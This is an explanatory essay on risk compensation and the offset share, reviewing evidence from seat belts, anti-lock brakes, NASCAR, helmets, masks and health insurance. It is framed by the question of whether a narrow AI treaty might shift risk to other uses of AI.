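# Risk compensation across domains: whether narrow safety rules lead to more risk-taking elsewhere

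## What is risk compensation, and what would it mean for it to cross from one domain to another?

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risk when something makes a person safer or makes them feel safer. Adams (1999), in *Risky Business*, gives the examples of trapeze artists with nets and rock climbers with ropes, who try things they would not try if a fall meant death. Most of the theory comes from road safety. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, quotes a 1938 paper by Gibson and Crooks, who thought that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because the driver soon learns the new stopping distance and keeps the same relative margin.

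The question arises for artificial intelligence because governments may regulate one use of the technology and leave the rest unregulated, temporarily or indefinitely. For example, a treaty could ban autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. The same treaty might not cover general-purpose models, which people can adapt to many uses. Much of catastrophic AI risk (the risk that AI contributes to mass death or to an irreversible loss of human control) would then remain. The worry is that this remaining risk would grow because governments, companies or voters who had dealt with the weapons would take more risk with other uses of AI.

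A treaty like that is a narrow rule, meaning that it restricts activity in one domain but not in related ones. A "domain" here is a class of activity with its own dangers and rules, such as driving, lending or weapons. The classic theories of risk compensation were developed for one domain, driving, and their implications for two are not obvious.

### The offset share

James Hedlund, in a lecture to injury-prevention specialists, described the risk compensation hypothesis as the claim that people "use up" additional safety through riskier actions. The offset share is the fraction of a measure's expected safety gain that changed behaviour cancels.

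Suppose that a device should cut deaths by 20% if nobody changes how they behave, and that deaths in fact fall by 15%. Five of the twenty expected points have gone missing, so the offset share is 5/20, or 25%. In general:

offset share = 1 − (actual reduction ÷ expected reduction)

If deaths don't change, the offset share is 1. If they rise by 5%, it is 1.25, and the measure has made things worse. If they fall by 24%, people have become more careful, and the offset share is −0.2.

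The traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans uses the same calculation with the opposite sign in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a book chapter on the site Science Serving Society. He sets the actual change equal to (1 + f) times the expected change, where f is the response of road users, so f is −0.25 in the case above. He also disliked the term "risk compensation" because it builds an explanation into the name of the thing observed. That seems a fair complaint, since the observed five-point shortfall could have several quite different explanations.

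The formula can give a positive offset share even if everyone drove exactly as before, because the expected figure is an estimate and the engineers may have overrated their device. The result also depends on whose deaths are counted. A device that protects the people inside a car does not protect pedestrians, who are still exposed to any faster driving it encourages.

### Safety as a price cut

The economist's account goes back to Sam Peltzman of the University of Chicago, who argued in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) that regulation had lowered the real cost of an accident and so prompted offsetting responses from drivers. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* credits Lave and Weber (1970) with the hypothesis and Peltzman with its first rigorous application.

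Drivers want speed, thrills and shorter trips, which Peltzman called driving intensity, but driving this way raises their risk of death. A safety device reduces that risk, so they drive more intensely, just as people buy more of a good when its price falls. This is rational, because drivers prefer taking part of the gain as safety and part as speed to taking it all as safety.

The theory allows compensation to offset some, all or more than all of a safety gain. Suppose a driver's risk is the intensity of the driving times the danger per unit of intensity, and a device cuts the danger per unit by 20%. If intensity rises by 6.25%, the risk is 0.80 × 1.0625 = 0.85 of its old level, which is the 15% reduction from the example above. Intensity would have to rise by 25% to cancel the device's benefit completely, and any larger increase would leave the driver at greater risk than before.

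The theory does not predict where in that range people end up. EconLog's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* compares this to the law of demand, which implies that people buy more when a price falls, but not that they buy so much more that their total spending rises. Peltzman's 1975 estimates, which made him famous, came out near a complete offset, but the theory does not require an offset that large. In an interview with Chicago Booth Review (2016), he called the early work primitive and said that his critics dispute the size of the response in particular cases, not the basic idea. He expects some response everywhere because a regulation stops people from doing something they still want to do.

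### Safety as a thermostat

Gerald Wilde, of Queen's University in Canada, made the much stronger claim in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982) that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the population's target level of risk. In his theory, people compare the risk they perceive with the risk they are willing to accept, and adjust their behavior until the two match.

*Accident Models* (2011), in the ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's handbook on workplace safety, compares this process to a thermostat. The dial sets a temperature, a thermometer reads the actual one, and any gap between them switches on the heating or cooling. A slow heater makes the temperature fluctuate, but only turning the dial changes the average. By analogy, a new safety device may reduce accidents until people notice that the roads have become safer and adjust their behaviour. The offset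 share then rises to 1 and stays there. Only measures that lower the target level of risk, such as rewards for accident-free work, are supposed to have a lasting effect.

The geographer John Adams extended the thermostat model to include interactions between people. In his version, everyone has some propensity to take risks, which varies from person to person and grows with the potential rewards, and each person's adjustments change the conditions for everyone else. Two drivers who meet on a road, for example, continually adjust to each other. A truck driver can do great harm to a cyclist and suffer hardly any, and Adams uses the truck driver to represent anyone who controls large risks. This matters for catastrophic risk because a company that responds only to its own losses can leave its behavior unchanged while the danger to everyone else grows.

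Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis does not explain in detail how people set their target level of risk, as Vrolix notes, or how anyone could measure it. Evans made the same criticism more forcefully, and thought the theory deserved about as much debate as the idea that the earth is flat. He argued that if researchers infer the risk that drivers perceive from crash rates, their reasoning is circular, because they then use that perceived risk to explain crash rates.

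*People interact closer when a face mask is worn* distinguishes the behaviour, risk compensation, from homeostasis, a proposed psychological cause of it. Risk compensation is observable: one behaviour lowers the chance of harm and leads to another that raises it. A finding that people compensate is not yet evidence for Wilde's homeostasis theory, since drivers would also compensate under Peltzman's account.

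An offset share above 1 can also be explained simply without a dial. Vrolix describes a model by Klebelsberg in which accidents depend on the gap between how safe people are and how safe they feel. For example, a clearer view at a junction may lead drivers to speed up by more than it warrants.

### What the theories imply for a second domain

Imagine a woman who drives and climbs. Each activity gives her a yearly risk of death of 10 in 100,000, so her total is 20. A new device cuts her driving risk to 8.

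If she holds to a target for driving alone, she drives faster until her driving risk is back at 10, and her climbing doesn't change. If her target covers her total risk, she can add the 2 back by taking more risk in either driving or climbing. If the device also limits her speed and she cannot override it, she can no longer add it back on the road, and the theory predicts that her climbing risk will rise to 12. A researcher who looked only at road deaths would then report an offset share of 0, although the share across both activities would be 1.

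So homeostasis predicts carry-over only if the target covers a person's total risk, and its supporters have described the target both as risk within one domain and as total risk. For traffic, they describe it as accidents per hour on the road. But the ILO Encyclopaedia also gives the example of a hypothetical cigarette that causes half as many deaths per cigarette smoked. In this example, smokers smoke twice as much, fewer of them quit, more people start, and deaths from smoking rise. Since people will accept no more total risk than before, they then cut down on other unhealthy habits, and the overall death rate from lifestyle stays roughly the same. The target here is total risk, and people become *more* careful in the second domain because they have taken more risk in the first. In the abstract of his paper, Wilde describes his extension of the theory from accidents to illness as speculative.

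On Peltzman's account, we would expect little to cross over, because the device made fast driving less dangerous but did not change the danger of climbing. There may still be some effect on climbing, for instance if the woman now spends her weekends driving instead. A variant that Vrolix takes from Dulisse treats the device as a windfall of safety, rather than as something that makes one activity less dangerous relative to others. People trade some of that windfall for other goods they value, which need not involve cars.

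The boundary between domains depends partly on how the person taking the risk thinks about them. *Heterogeneity in Risk-Taking During the COVID-19 Pandemic* separates compensation within the domain of health from compensation in other domains, and calls the latter "more speculative". It also raises the possibility that people keep mental accounts by broad motive ("being healthy") rather than by single behaviour ("drinking"). A defence ministry might likewise put drones and cyberattacks in a single account for national security. But a ministry is not a person, and it is far from clear that it adjusts its behaviour to maintain a set level of risk. The price theory applies better to ministries, since organisations respond to costs whether or not they have feelings about risk.

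### Four effects that share a name

People who worry that a narrow AI rule could backfire often call this "risk compensation", a term that can refer to at least four different things.

In *compensation proper*, someone who is safer, or feels safer, takes more risk because of it, like the climber with the rope. Companies can do it too. Times Higher Education's *Hard facts and erratic people* recounts how the Davy lamp, a safety lamp for miners, allowed mining to extend into methane-rich air. Insurers call it "moral hazard" when the protection is an insurance policy.

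*Displacement* means moving a risky activity from where a rule penalizes it to where no rule applies. For example, a town puts speed cameras on its main road, and drivers in a hurry speed on the side streets instead. They do this to avoid the cameras, not because they feel safer. It can be hard to tell displacement from compensation using accident figures alone. Wilde, Robertson and Pless, in *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, debate whether making one location safer brings more accidents at another. If it does, either displacement or compensation could be the cause.

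In *free-riding on safety*, a person or company cuts its own safety effort because a rule obliges someone else to supply it. For example, parents might look at their phones at the pool once the law requires a lifeguard there. This overlaps with risk compensation, since the lifeguard makes the children safer. The difference is that the lifeguard does the same job as the parents, so the lifeguard's watching can replace theirs and save them the effort.

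*Crowding out of support* occurs when adopting one safety measure weakens political support for another. For example, parents campaign for a crossing outside a school and a lower speed limit. The council builds the crossing, the campaign dissolves, and the speed limit stays the same. The loss is the lower limit that was never introduced, even though drivers may behave just as they did before.

In the opposite case, called complementarity, reducing one danger makes reducing another more worthwhile or more likely. A man who gives up smoking can expect to live longer, so he has more to gain from looking after his blood pressure. Habits can also carry over. Evans raises the possibility that a lower speed limit on one kind of road also slows people down on roads where the limit has not changed. Such a measure does more good than its designers expected, and an offset share that covered both domains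 would be negative.

The labels matter because the effects have different causes, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

| Effect | What sets it off | What evidence would show it | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation proper | The actor is safer, or feels safer | People with the protection take more risk than similar people without it | Protection that nobody notices; rewards for safe results |
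| Displacement | A rule raises the cost of an activity in one place | The activity falls where the rule binds and rises where it does not | A wider rule |
| Free-riding on safety | A rule obliges someone else to act | Safety effort falls among those whom the rule leaves out | Duties or liability for every party |
| Crowding out of support | People take the problem as solved, or run out of attention | Demand for further measures drops after one passes | A commitment to later measures in the same law |

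Suppose governments signed a treaty on autonomous weapons, and five years later general-purpose models had become more dangerous than anyone had forecast. Defence ministries might have moved their money from drones to AI for cyberattacks, in which case the treaty was too narrow. The models' developers might have stopped testing for military misuse because the treaty gave that duty to arms manufacturers, and banning more weapons would not bring that testing back. Legislators might have assumed that AI had been dealt with. Generals who no longer feared a surprise attack by machines might have taken more risks with AI in other roles. Or the treaty might have played no part, and the models would have become just as dangerous without it.

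## How much more risk do people take when they are made safer?

Most research on this question responds to Peltzman's 1975 estimate. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have certain safety features, including seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. Peltzman used accident data from 1947 to 1972 and fitted a model to the years before the rules, based on income, alcohol, speed, the share of young drivers and a few other variables. He then projected the model forward to estimate how many people would have died without the rules. As Vrolix recounts, he found that the rules had made no difference to the death rate, which puts the offset share at about 1. Accidents that damaged only property had increased, and some deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians.

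Peltzman described the result a little differently in a 2016 interview with Chicago Booth Review. He said the rules caused more accidents but milder ones, so the number of drivers killed stayed the same. That would mean drivers offset their own gain in safety by taking more risk, whereas the other version would mean that fewer drivers died but their faster driving killed more pedestrians.

Nobody can observe the deaths that would have happened without the rules, so estimates of the rules' effect depend on how those deaths are projected. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed to several studies that had found substantial falls in occupant deaths. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) used data on 236,000 individual vehicles instead of national trends, and linked the standards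 to about 37,000 fewer deaths. Regulated cars also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory would predict more.

*Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) kept Peltzman's general method but extended the data to 1981 and added variables he had left out, such as the average weight of cars and the share of driving on rural roads. It found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel out the lives saved inside cars. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no offset.

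### Seat belts

Vrolix cites estimates that seat belts cut the chance of dying by 40 to 50% for people in the front of a car and by about 25% for those in the back. Belts don't protect pedestrians or cyclists, so researchers use deaths in those groups as a rough measure of how carefully people drive. If those deaths rise after a belt law, drivers have probably become less careful.

Some early studies found that deaths rose among people outside the car after seat-belt laws took effect. Harvey and Durbin (1986) looked at monthly British figures from 1969 to 1984. After a belt law took effect in January 1983, casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, but deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. Harvey and Durbin did not rule out other causes. Evans and Graham (1991) pooled data from 50 US states and found that belt laws cut occupant deaths by about 8%, in line with engineers'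 predictions. But in states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a car for something else, pedestrian deaths rose by 8.7%. A rise in those states is a little odd, since a weakly enforced law should change fewer drivers' habits.

The same percentage changes can give very different offset shares, depending on how many people in each group die to begin with. If 500 occupants and 100 pedestrians die each year, an 8% fall in occupant deaths saves 40 people and an 8.7% rise in pedestrian deaths means about 9 more die, so the offset share is 0.22. If 100 of each die, the law saves 8 occupants but about 9 more pedestrians die, so the offset share is slightly above 1.

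Later studies with better data mostly failed to find the pedestrian effect. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data on actual belt use in every US jurisdiction. They also accounted for the possibility that people buckle up more where roads are more dangerous, which could make belts look useless. They found that belt use reduced total deaths, with no significant evidence that it makes people drive worse.

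The reduction was still significantly smaller than the US road-safety agency had estimated. If driving didn't change, the agency's estimate may have been too high, or the people who started wearing belts because of the new laws may already have been safer drivers than those who stayed unbelted.

Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced Cohen and Einav's estimate that the laws cut occupant deaths by 4 to 6%. They then added 22 years of data and used newer statistical methods that allow a law's effect to vary between states and over time. Their updated estimate was 5 to 9% for laws that let police stop a car because someone is unbelted, according to FORRT's replication atlas entry, *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*.

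Researchers who observe drivers directly do find some compensation. Vrolix describes a go-kart experiment by Streff and Geller (1988) in which drivers who started without a belt sped up after putting one on. Janssen (1994) had people who normally went unbelted wear belts on a 105 km motorway route in the Netherlands. They drove faster, and in a follow-up, new wearers were still driving faster and were more likely to follow closely. These results are compatible with the death statistics if the change in driving is small compared with the protection a belt gives.

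### Brakes and airbags

Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking, so drivers can still steer while braking hard. In Munich, Aschenbrenner and Biehl followed a taxi fleet in which some cars had anti-lock brakes and otherwise identical cars did not. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, took corners more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and got into more situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. An accident rate that does not fall means an offset share of at least 1, whatever safety gain the engineers had expected.

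A Norwegian team found something similar among taxis driving between Oslo and its airport. Those with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front by 2.2 seconds on average, and those without by 2.8. (Drivers in simulators have also followed more closely when a cruise-control system managed the distance for them.)

Accident records from ordinary traffic also show little net benefit from anti-lock brakes, but risk-taking explains only part of this. Evans and Gerrish (1996) studied two-car crashes in five US states. On wet roads, a car with anti-lock brakes was 32% less likely to run into the car ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, probably because it stops faster than the car behind it can. The increase in crashes from behind cancels most of the benefit even if nobody drives differently. Evans and Gerrish found better evidence of changed behaviour on dry roads, where cars with anti-lock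 brakes were 23% more likely to hit a moving car in front.

Farmer and colleagues (1997) found the reverse of Peltzman's pattern. Cars with anti-lock brakes were involved in fewer crashes that killed people outside the car but more that killed their own occupants, often by rolling over or leaving the road. Farmer's team attributed the first result to drivers being able to steer around obstacles while braking. Such swerves may also have sent some cars off the road.

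Airbags, by contrast, cannot prevent a collision. When 21 car models gained a driver's airbag as standard, Hoffer and Millner (1992) found that collision claims rose for 18 of them, relative to other cars. That suggests that people drove these cars more aggressively, or that different people bought them. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* examines the second possibility using data on individual drivers. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to acquire airbags and anti-lock brakes, but neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. The paper concludes that drivers traded the extra safety for faster trips. That may be true, but a real benefit too small to detect would have produced the same result.

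### Racing drivers

Stock-car racing avoids many of these problems. *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (Building Speed, 2015) points out that the cars are similar, the drivers are all highly skilled, the organisers mandate the safety equipment, and races seldom take place in the wet. More careful drivers therefore can't choose more dangerous cars. In *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007), Sobel and Nesbit used public race and accident records from 1972 to 1993 and found that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer.

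This regulation led to more crashes, but Jayski's *Study* (2007) records that total injuries still fell, because the extra recklessness only partly offset the benefit of the equipment. People nonetheless often cite it as a case where regulation backfired.

The blog Sex, Drugs, Economics (2014) reports that Andrew Maness studied 662 races between 1994 and 2013 and found that recklessness rose by up to 3.8% when driver safety improved by 10%. If harm is proportional to recklessness times the danger of each reckless act, the new level of harm is at most 0.90 × 1.038 = 0.934 of the old one. Harm therefore fell by at least 6.6% instead of 10%, so the added recklessness offset at most about a third of the safety gain. Racing drivers win money and trophies by taking risks, so it would be surprising if commuters offset a larger share.

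### Helmets, drugs, masks and vaccines

*Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 23 studies of whether cyclists ride more dangerously because they feel protected by a helmet, as opponents of helmet laws often argue. Eighteen did not support the idea, three had mixed results and two supported it. Both supporting studies came from one British laboratory, and one of them, by Gamble and Walker (2016), measured risk-taking with a computer balloon game, not on a bicycle. In ten studies, cyclists with helmets behaved more safely than those without.

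That tally is less decisive than it looks. Careful people are more likely to wear helmets, so comparing wearers with non-wearers can hide compensation. Only three of the studies observed the same cyclists both with and without a helmet. Esmaeilikia and colleagues count all three as not supporting risk compensation, although in one of them habitual wearers rode more slowly without a helmet. They argue that slowing down without a helmet doesn't prove that anyone speeds up when putting one on. This seems too strict, since those cyclists did ride faster with a helmet than without. People who were not used to helmets showed no difference in speed.

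Helmet laws avoid part of the selection problem because they also lead people to wear helmets who would not have chosen to. In New South Wales, helmet use among cyclists aged 16 or older rose from 25% to 77% after a law passed, and cyclists obeyed traffic rules slightly more often than before. The report that gives these figures was not peer-reviewed, and it measured rule-breaking, which can stay the same even if cyclists ride faster.

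The worry about pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), medication that people without HIV take to avoid catching it, is that users will stop using condoms. *Give PrEP a chance* objects to calling this risk compensation, and distinguishes risk compensation from disinhibition, a loss of self-restraint caused, for example, by being drunk. The offset share also depends on which infection one counts. PrEP protects against HIV but not syphilis, so a user who gives up condoms could remain well protected against HIV while becoming much more exposed to syphilis.

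In the Covid pandemic, the dispute was over whether masks would make people stand closer together. According to the review *Risk compensation in times of COVID-19*, which set out to qualify their claim, Mantzari and colleagues (2020) claimed that risk compensation did not exist. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) mention a study in which people who wore masks outdoors voluntarily kept a greater distance from others. Garza and colleagues attribute this to free choice, and compare it to delivery drivers who set their own goal for stopping at junctions and then also used their turn signals and seat belts more. Drivers whose managers set the goal met it too, but did not start using their signals and seat belts more. But people who choose to wear a mask are also likely to be more cautious to begin with, which may explain the distance they kept.

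*People interact closer when a face mask is worn* reports an experiment that avoids this problem because the researchers decided who wore the mask. In Paris in 2021, they asked more than 4,500 pedestrians for directions from a metre away, sometimes with a mask and sometimes without. Pedestrians stood 1 to 4 cm closer to a masked researcher. In a virtual-reality version with 64 participants, people came 12 to 18% closer to a masked character. Those whose estimate of the risk had not changed did not come measurably closer.

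The researchers then modelled infection risk using extreme values, with a mask that stops only half of the risk and a person who moves 15 cm closer because of it. The shorter distance still did not fully cancel the mask's protection. They had to assume how quickly infection risk falls with distance, so the model supports an offset share below 1 but does not give its value.

For vaccines, the most recent meta-analysis is *Does COVID-19 vaccination affect risk perception and adherence to preventive behaviors?* (2025). It pools six studies with 9,115 participants and finds almost identical perceived risk in vaccinated and unvaccinated people (70.3 and 70.8 out of 100). This figure measures beliefs about risk, not behavior, so it doesn't support the paper's suggestion that the null result may reflect risk compensation. One of the studies it reviews found 22% less distancing and 15% less handwashing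 after vaccination, but many people were probably taking fewer precautions over the same months whether or not they were vaccinated. People with booster doses were more likely to take precautions than those with fewer doses or none.

### Hedlund's four conditions

Hedlund proposed in 2000 that people compensate for a safety measure only if four conditions are met, which Vrolix sets out as an index. They must notice the measure, and it must affect them, either physically or by making them feel safer. They must also have a motive to take more risk and the freedom to do so. Drivers usually have that freedom because police enforce most traffic laws loosely.

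| Measure | Noticed, and felt? | Motive for more risk | Freedom to take it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-lock brakes in taxis | Yes, through the pedal | Strong: quicker trips | Wide | Offset share of about 1 |
| Safety equipment in NASCAR | Yes | Very strong: winning | Wide during a race | More crashes, fewer injuries |
| Seat-belt laws | Yes, until it becomes a habit | Moderate | Wide | Small or no offset |
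| Bicycle helmets | Yes | Moderate | Wide | Little or no offset |
| Face masks | Yes | Weak: few people want to stand nearer a stranger | Wide | A few centimetres |

The conditions fit the extreme cases well. They also cast doubt on Peltzman's original figure, since few drivers know whether their steering column absorbs energy. If drivers did not compensate for the parts of the package they never noticed, they would have had to overcompensate for the seat belts to cancel the whole benefit.

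Helmets are harder to reconcile with the index. Cyclists notice them, many feel safer in them, and nothing prevents a cyclist from going faster. The index can explain the lack of compensation only if the motive was weak, and no one measured the motive separately. If researchers infer the strength of a motive from whether people compensated, no result can contradict the index. A fair test would rate each safety measure on all four conditions before anyone knew the result.

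Rune Elvik, building on work by Bjørnskau and Amundsen, adds that people are more likely to compensate for a measure that makes accidents less probable than for one that makes injuries less severe. This distinction is easier to check in advance. A driver notices better brakes at every junction but learns what an airbag does only in a crash. This would explain why people compensate more for better brakes than for seat belts or helmets. NASCAR is an exception, since its drivers crash more even though much of their safety equipment protects them only once they have crashed. Professional racers may think about crashes more than other people do.

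### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates differ partly because studies measure the effect at different times. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, deaths and injuries fell sharply at first because drivers took more care on roads that felt dangerous. Within about a year, accident rates had returned to their old level, so a study of only the first month would have greatly overstated the switch's benefit. Drivers also need time to learn what a new safety device allows them to do, so an early study can underestimate the offset. By the time of a late study, the roads, cars and drinking laws have changed too, which makes the offset harder to isolate.

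Selection can bias estimates of risk compensation in either direction. Sheehan-Connor (2014) notes that safer cars may attract riskier drivers, in which case their crash records will look like compensation even if nobody has changed how they drive. If careful people buy the safer cars, the bias hides real compensation. Observing the same drivers before and after they get a safer car would address this, but it is expensive, and drivers who know that someone is watching may behave better than usual.

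Harm to third parties is part of the offset, so a study that leaves out pedestrian deaths will miss some of it. These deaths can also reveal careless driving that seat belts hide from the occupant figures. But the US has fewer pedestrian deaths than occupant deaths, so they fluctuate proportionally more from year to year, and they also depend on how much people walk. A study that relies on them can therefore mistake a bad year for a change in behaviour.

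### The dagger in the steering wheel

Economists like to answer the null results with a thought experiment in which the steering column holds a six-inch dagger pointing at the driver's chest instead of an airbag. FEE's *Can Safety Regulations Make Us Less Safe?* (2017) uses it to argue that tailgaters on the motorway would soon leave more space, and they surely would. Some people conclude from this that safety features must make driving much more reckless.

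The dagger is good evidence that drivers respond to danger, but we can't infer much from it about how much a normal safety device changes their driving. If the dagger made a crash 20 times as deadly and drivers responded by halving their driving intensity, the roads would look completely different, although each driver would still face ten times the old risk. The elasticity, roughly the percentage by which intensity falls for each 1% increase in danger, would be about 0.23. If the same elasticity applied to a device that made crashes 20% less deadly, intensity would rise by only about 5%. That would cancel about a fifth of the safety gain, an offset too small for most studies of traffic deaths to detect reliably.

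So the dagger example and the null results can both be right. For belts, helmets, masks and racing equipment, the evidence fits an offset share between 0 and a half, probably toward the lower end for people who are not racing. The share could be below 0 if a safety measure prompts people to take more care in general, but most of the studies that suggest this compare cautious people with less cautious ones.

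There is little evidence for shares clearly above 1. Calkins and Zlatoper (2001) found higher total deaths in US states with belt laws, but they used only two years of data, and states with dangerous roads may have passed such laws sooner. Anti-lock brakes on cars are the main exception to the lower range, since several studies found no net reduction in accidents. If people can feel a new device working and have a reason to exploit it, a share near 1 is a better guess than one near 0.

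## Does protection against one danger make people bolder about a different one?

Peltzman's price theory implies that a device that makes driving safer should have little effect on how people climb. But two other economic theories do connect unrelated dangers. The theory of background risk implies that people who escape one danger become bolder about others, while the theory of competing risks implies that they become more careful.

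### Background risk

Suppose a man has savings of 100, and a friend offers him a bet on a coin toss. He wins 26 on heads and loses 20 on tails. He is also waiting for the verdict in a lawsuit, which is equally likely to bring him 50 or cost him 50. Economists call the lawsuit a background risk, because he bears it whether or not he takes the bet. The lawsuit can affect whether he takes the bet, even though the coin toss has nothing to do with the verdict.

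It does affect his choice if a loss hurts more when he is poorer. A common way to model this is to assume his satisfaction rises with the logarithm of his wealth. The sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so when each option's outcomes are equally likely, he can multiply the wealth levels each option could leave him with and choose the option with the larger product.

Without the lawsuit, the bet leaves him with 126 or 80. The product is 10,080, which is more than 100 × 100 = 10,000, so he accepts. With the lawsuit, he has 150 or 50 if he refuses the bet. If he accepts, the four equally likely outcomes are 176, 130, 76 and 30. Their product is about 52.2 million, while refusing gives 150² × 50² = 56.25 million, so he refuses.

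He refuses the bet because he might lose the lawsuit. If he wins the lawsuit, the bet is slightly more attractive than before (176 × 130 is 1.7% above 150²). But if he loses, he is risking 20 of his last 50, and 76 × 30 is 8.8% below 50².

If he were insured against the lawsuit, he would therefore accept a bet he would otherwise refuse. Critics of narrow safety rules worry about this kind of boldness. But here the most he can lose has fallen from 50 to 20, so he is still safer than he was.

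*Risk Vulnerability and the Tempering Effect of Background Risk* (Gollier and Pratt, 1996) calls a person "risk vulnerable" if an unfair background risk, such as one that loses money on average, makes them more cautious about every other independent risk. *A test of risk vulnerability in the wider population* (Bacon, Conte and Moffatt) defines the term using a background risk whose gains and losses average out to zero.

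Not everyone has to be risk vulnerable. If a man disliked a given bet equally at every level of wealth, the lawsuit would not change how he felt about the bet. But Bacon and colleagues cite field and laboratory evidence that people take more risk as they become wealthier, which makes such a constant attitude less plausible.

Pratt and Zeckhauser (1987), in *Proper Risk Aversion*, had already studied a similar condition, which says that one undesirable gamble can never make another, independent one desirable. They pointed out that insurance can encourage people who meet this condition to take other risks but can't discourage them. Freeman (2017), in *Risk Taking with Background Risk under Recursive Rank-Dependent Utility*, also derives the result for people who depart from the standard theory by giving some outcomes more weight than their probability warrants, provided they evaluate the two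 risks in stages.

The effect of a background risk depends heavily on its size. With no lawsuit, the man needs a possible win of 25 before he will risk losing 20. A lawsuit over 50 raises this to about 30, but a lawsuit over 5 raises it only to 25.03. Making the background risk ten times smaller therefore makes its effect more than a hundred times smaller. So a safety measure that removes only a small danger should hardly change what people do elsewhere. Partial protection from a large danger may not change a particular decision either. For example, if insurance reduced the lawsuit from 50 to 40, he would still refuse the original bet.

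### Health insurance and the stock market

Medical bills are a background risk for anyone deciding whether to own shares. Patients on Medicare, the US public health insurance for people over 65, pay part of the cost of their care. Some buy a private top-up policy called Medigap, some get top-up cover through an employer, and some join a health maintenance organisation (HMO), where their bills are often smaller.

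In *Medical Expenditure Risk and Household Portfolio Choice*, Goldman and Maestas (2005) estimated that a Medigap or employer policy increased risky asset holding by 6 percentage points compared with basic Medicare alone. HMO membership increased it by 12 points. These effects are large because only half of their sample held risky assets. Their later estimates are about a point higher in each case.

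To estimate how extra insurance affects share ownership, Goldman and Maestas used differences between counties in the price of Medigap and in how common HMOs were among people outside Medicare. Comparing people with and without extra insurance would be misleading, since cautious people may both buy more insurance and avoid shares. The county differences affect which insurance a pensioner has but, ideally, have no other connection with whether she owns shares. That assumption could fail if, for instance, HMOs are most common in prosperous cities where more people own shares anyway.

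A change in the law avoids some of this difficulty. Medicare began covering prescription drugs in 2006, and *The Role Of Medical Expenditure Risk In Portfolio Allocation Decisions* (2017) found that people eligible for Medicare increased their risky investments relative to a comparison group. But the government pays much of the cost, so the change also made pensioners richer, and that alone might have led them to buy more shares.

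Results from other countries are mixed. *Private Health Insurance and Financial Risk Taking in Spain* found that people with private policies took more financial risk. But *An Empirical Study on the Influence of the Basic Medical Insurance* found that Chinese households in a public scheme for urban and rural residents were 12.1% less likely to hold risky assets than households without medical insurance. Poorer or more cautious households may be more likely to join the scheme, which could explain the difference. The Spanish paper also cites a Chinese study by Li and colleagues in which better insurance was associated with greater willingness to hold risky assets.

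The effect may also be limited to people who were already close to investing. According to the Spanish paper, Christelis and colleagues found that Medicare eligibility affected share ownership only among college-educated households. A household that has no savings or knows nothing about shares will probably stay out of the market however safe it feels.

In *Health Heterogeneity, Portfolio Choice and Wealth Inequality*, Jung and Tran (2026) find that Americans in poor health are less likely to own shares, even among people with similar education, and that the gap opens in midlife and widens toward retirement. Poor health increases medical bills, but it also reduces earnings, which leaves people with less to invest. Comparing healthy and sick people therefore gives weaker evidence for the theory than observing what happens when people's insurance changes.

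The insurance studies are the best evidence that protection against one danger makes people bolder about another. But both dangers in these studies threaten the same savings, and pensioners who buy shares can expect to earn more on average in return for the risk. The studies don't show whether someone with good health insurance drives faster.

### A helmet and a balloon

Gamble and Walker's helmet experiment, mentioned in the previous section, is more informative about unrelated dangers than about cycling. They told 80 adults they were in an eye-tracking study. The tracker was attached to a bicycle helmet for 39 of them and to a baseball cap for the other 41. The eye-tracking was fake, and nobody told the participants that the helmet was there for safety.

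The participants then inflated balloons on a computer screen by pressing a button, earning pretend money with each pump. They could bank the money at any time, but each balloon burst at a random point between 1 and 128 pumps, and if it burst before they banked, they lost whatever they had earned on it. Each person played 30 balloons. On the balloons that did not burst, the helmet group averaged 40.4 pumps and the cap group 31.1.

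The helmet couldn't protect anyone from losing pretend money, and the laboratory held no danger for it to reduce. The result therefore doesn't fit the theory of background risk, or Hedlund's rule that people compensate only for protection they notice. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet unconsciously brought ideas of safety to mind, an effect psychologists call "priming", and that this made people more willing to take risks of any kind. The helmet didn't measurably change how anxious people felt, so it probably didn't work by calming them.

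The University of Bath's statement, *Helmet wearing increases risk taking and sensation seeking*, suggested that the findings, which came from a balloon game, might apply to decisions on the battlefield. The paper was more cautious, and stated that the result would matter for real hazards only if researchers could reproduce it in real settings.

Radun and Lajunen, in *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect*, objected that the experimenters knew the study's purpose and fitted the headgear themselves. The experimenters could have unintentionally conveyed their expectations, which in some experiments has produced larger effects than the one in the balloon game. The original paper also doesn't explain how participants were recruited. If they were students at Bath, they may have heard of the laboratory's well-publicised helmet research and guessed what the helmet was for.

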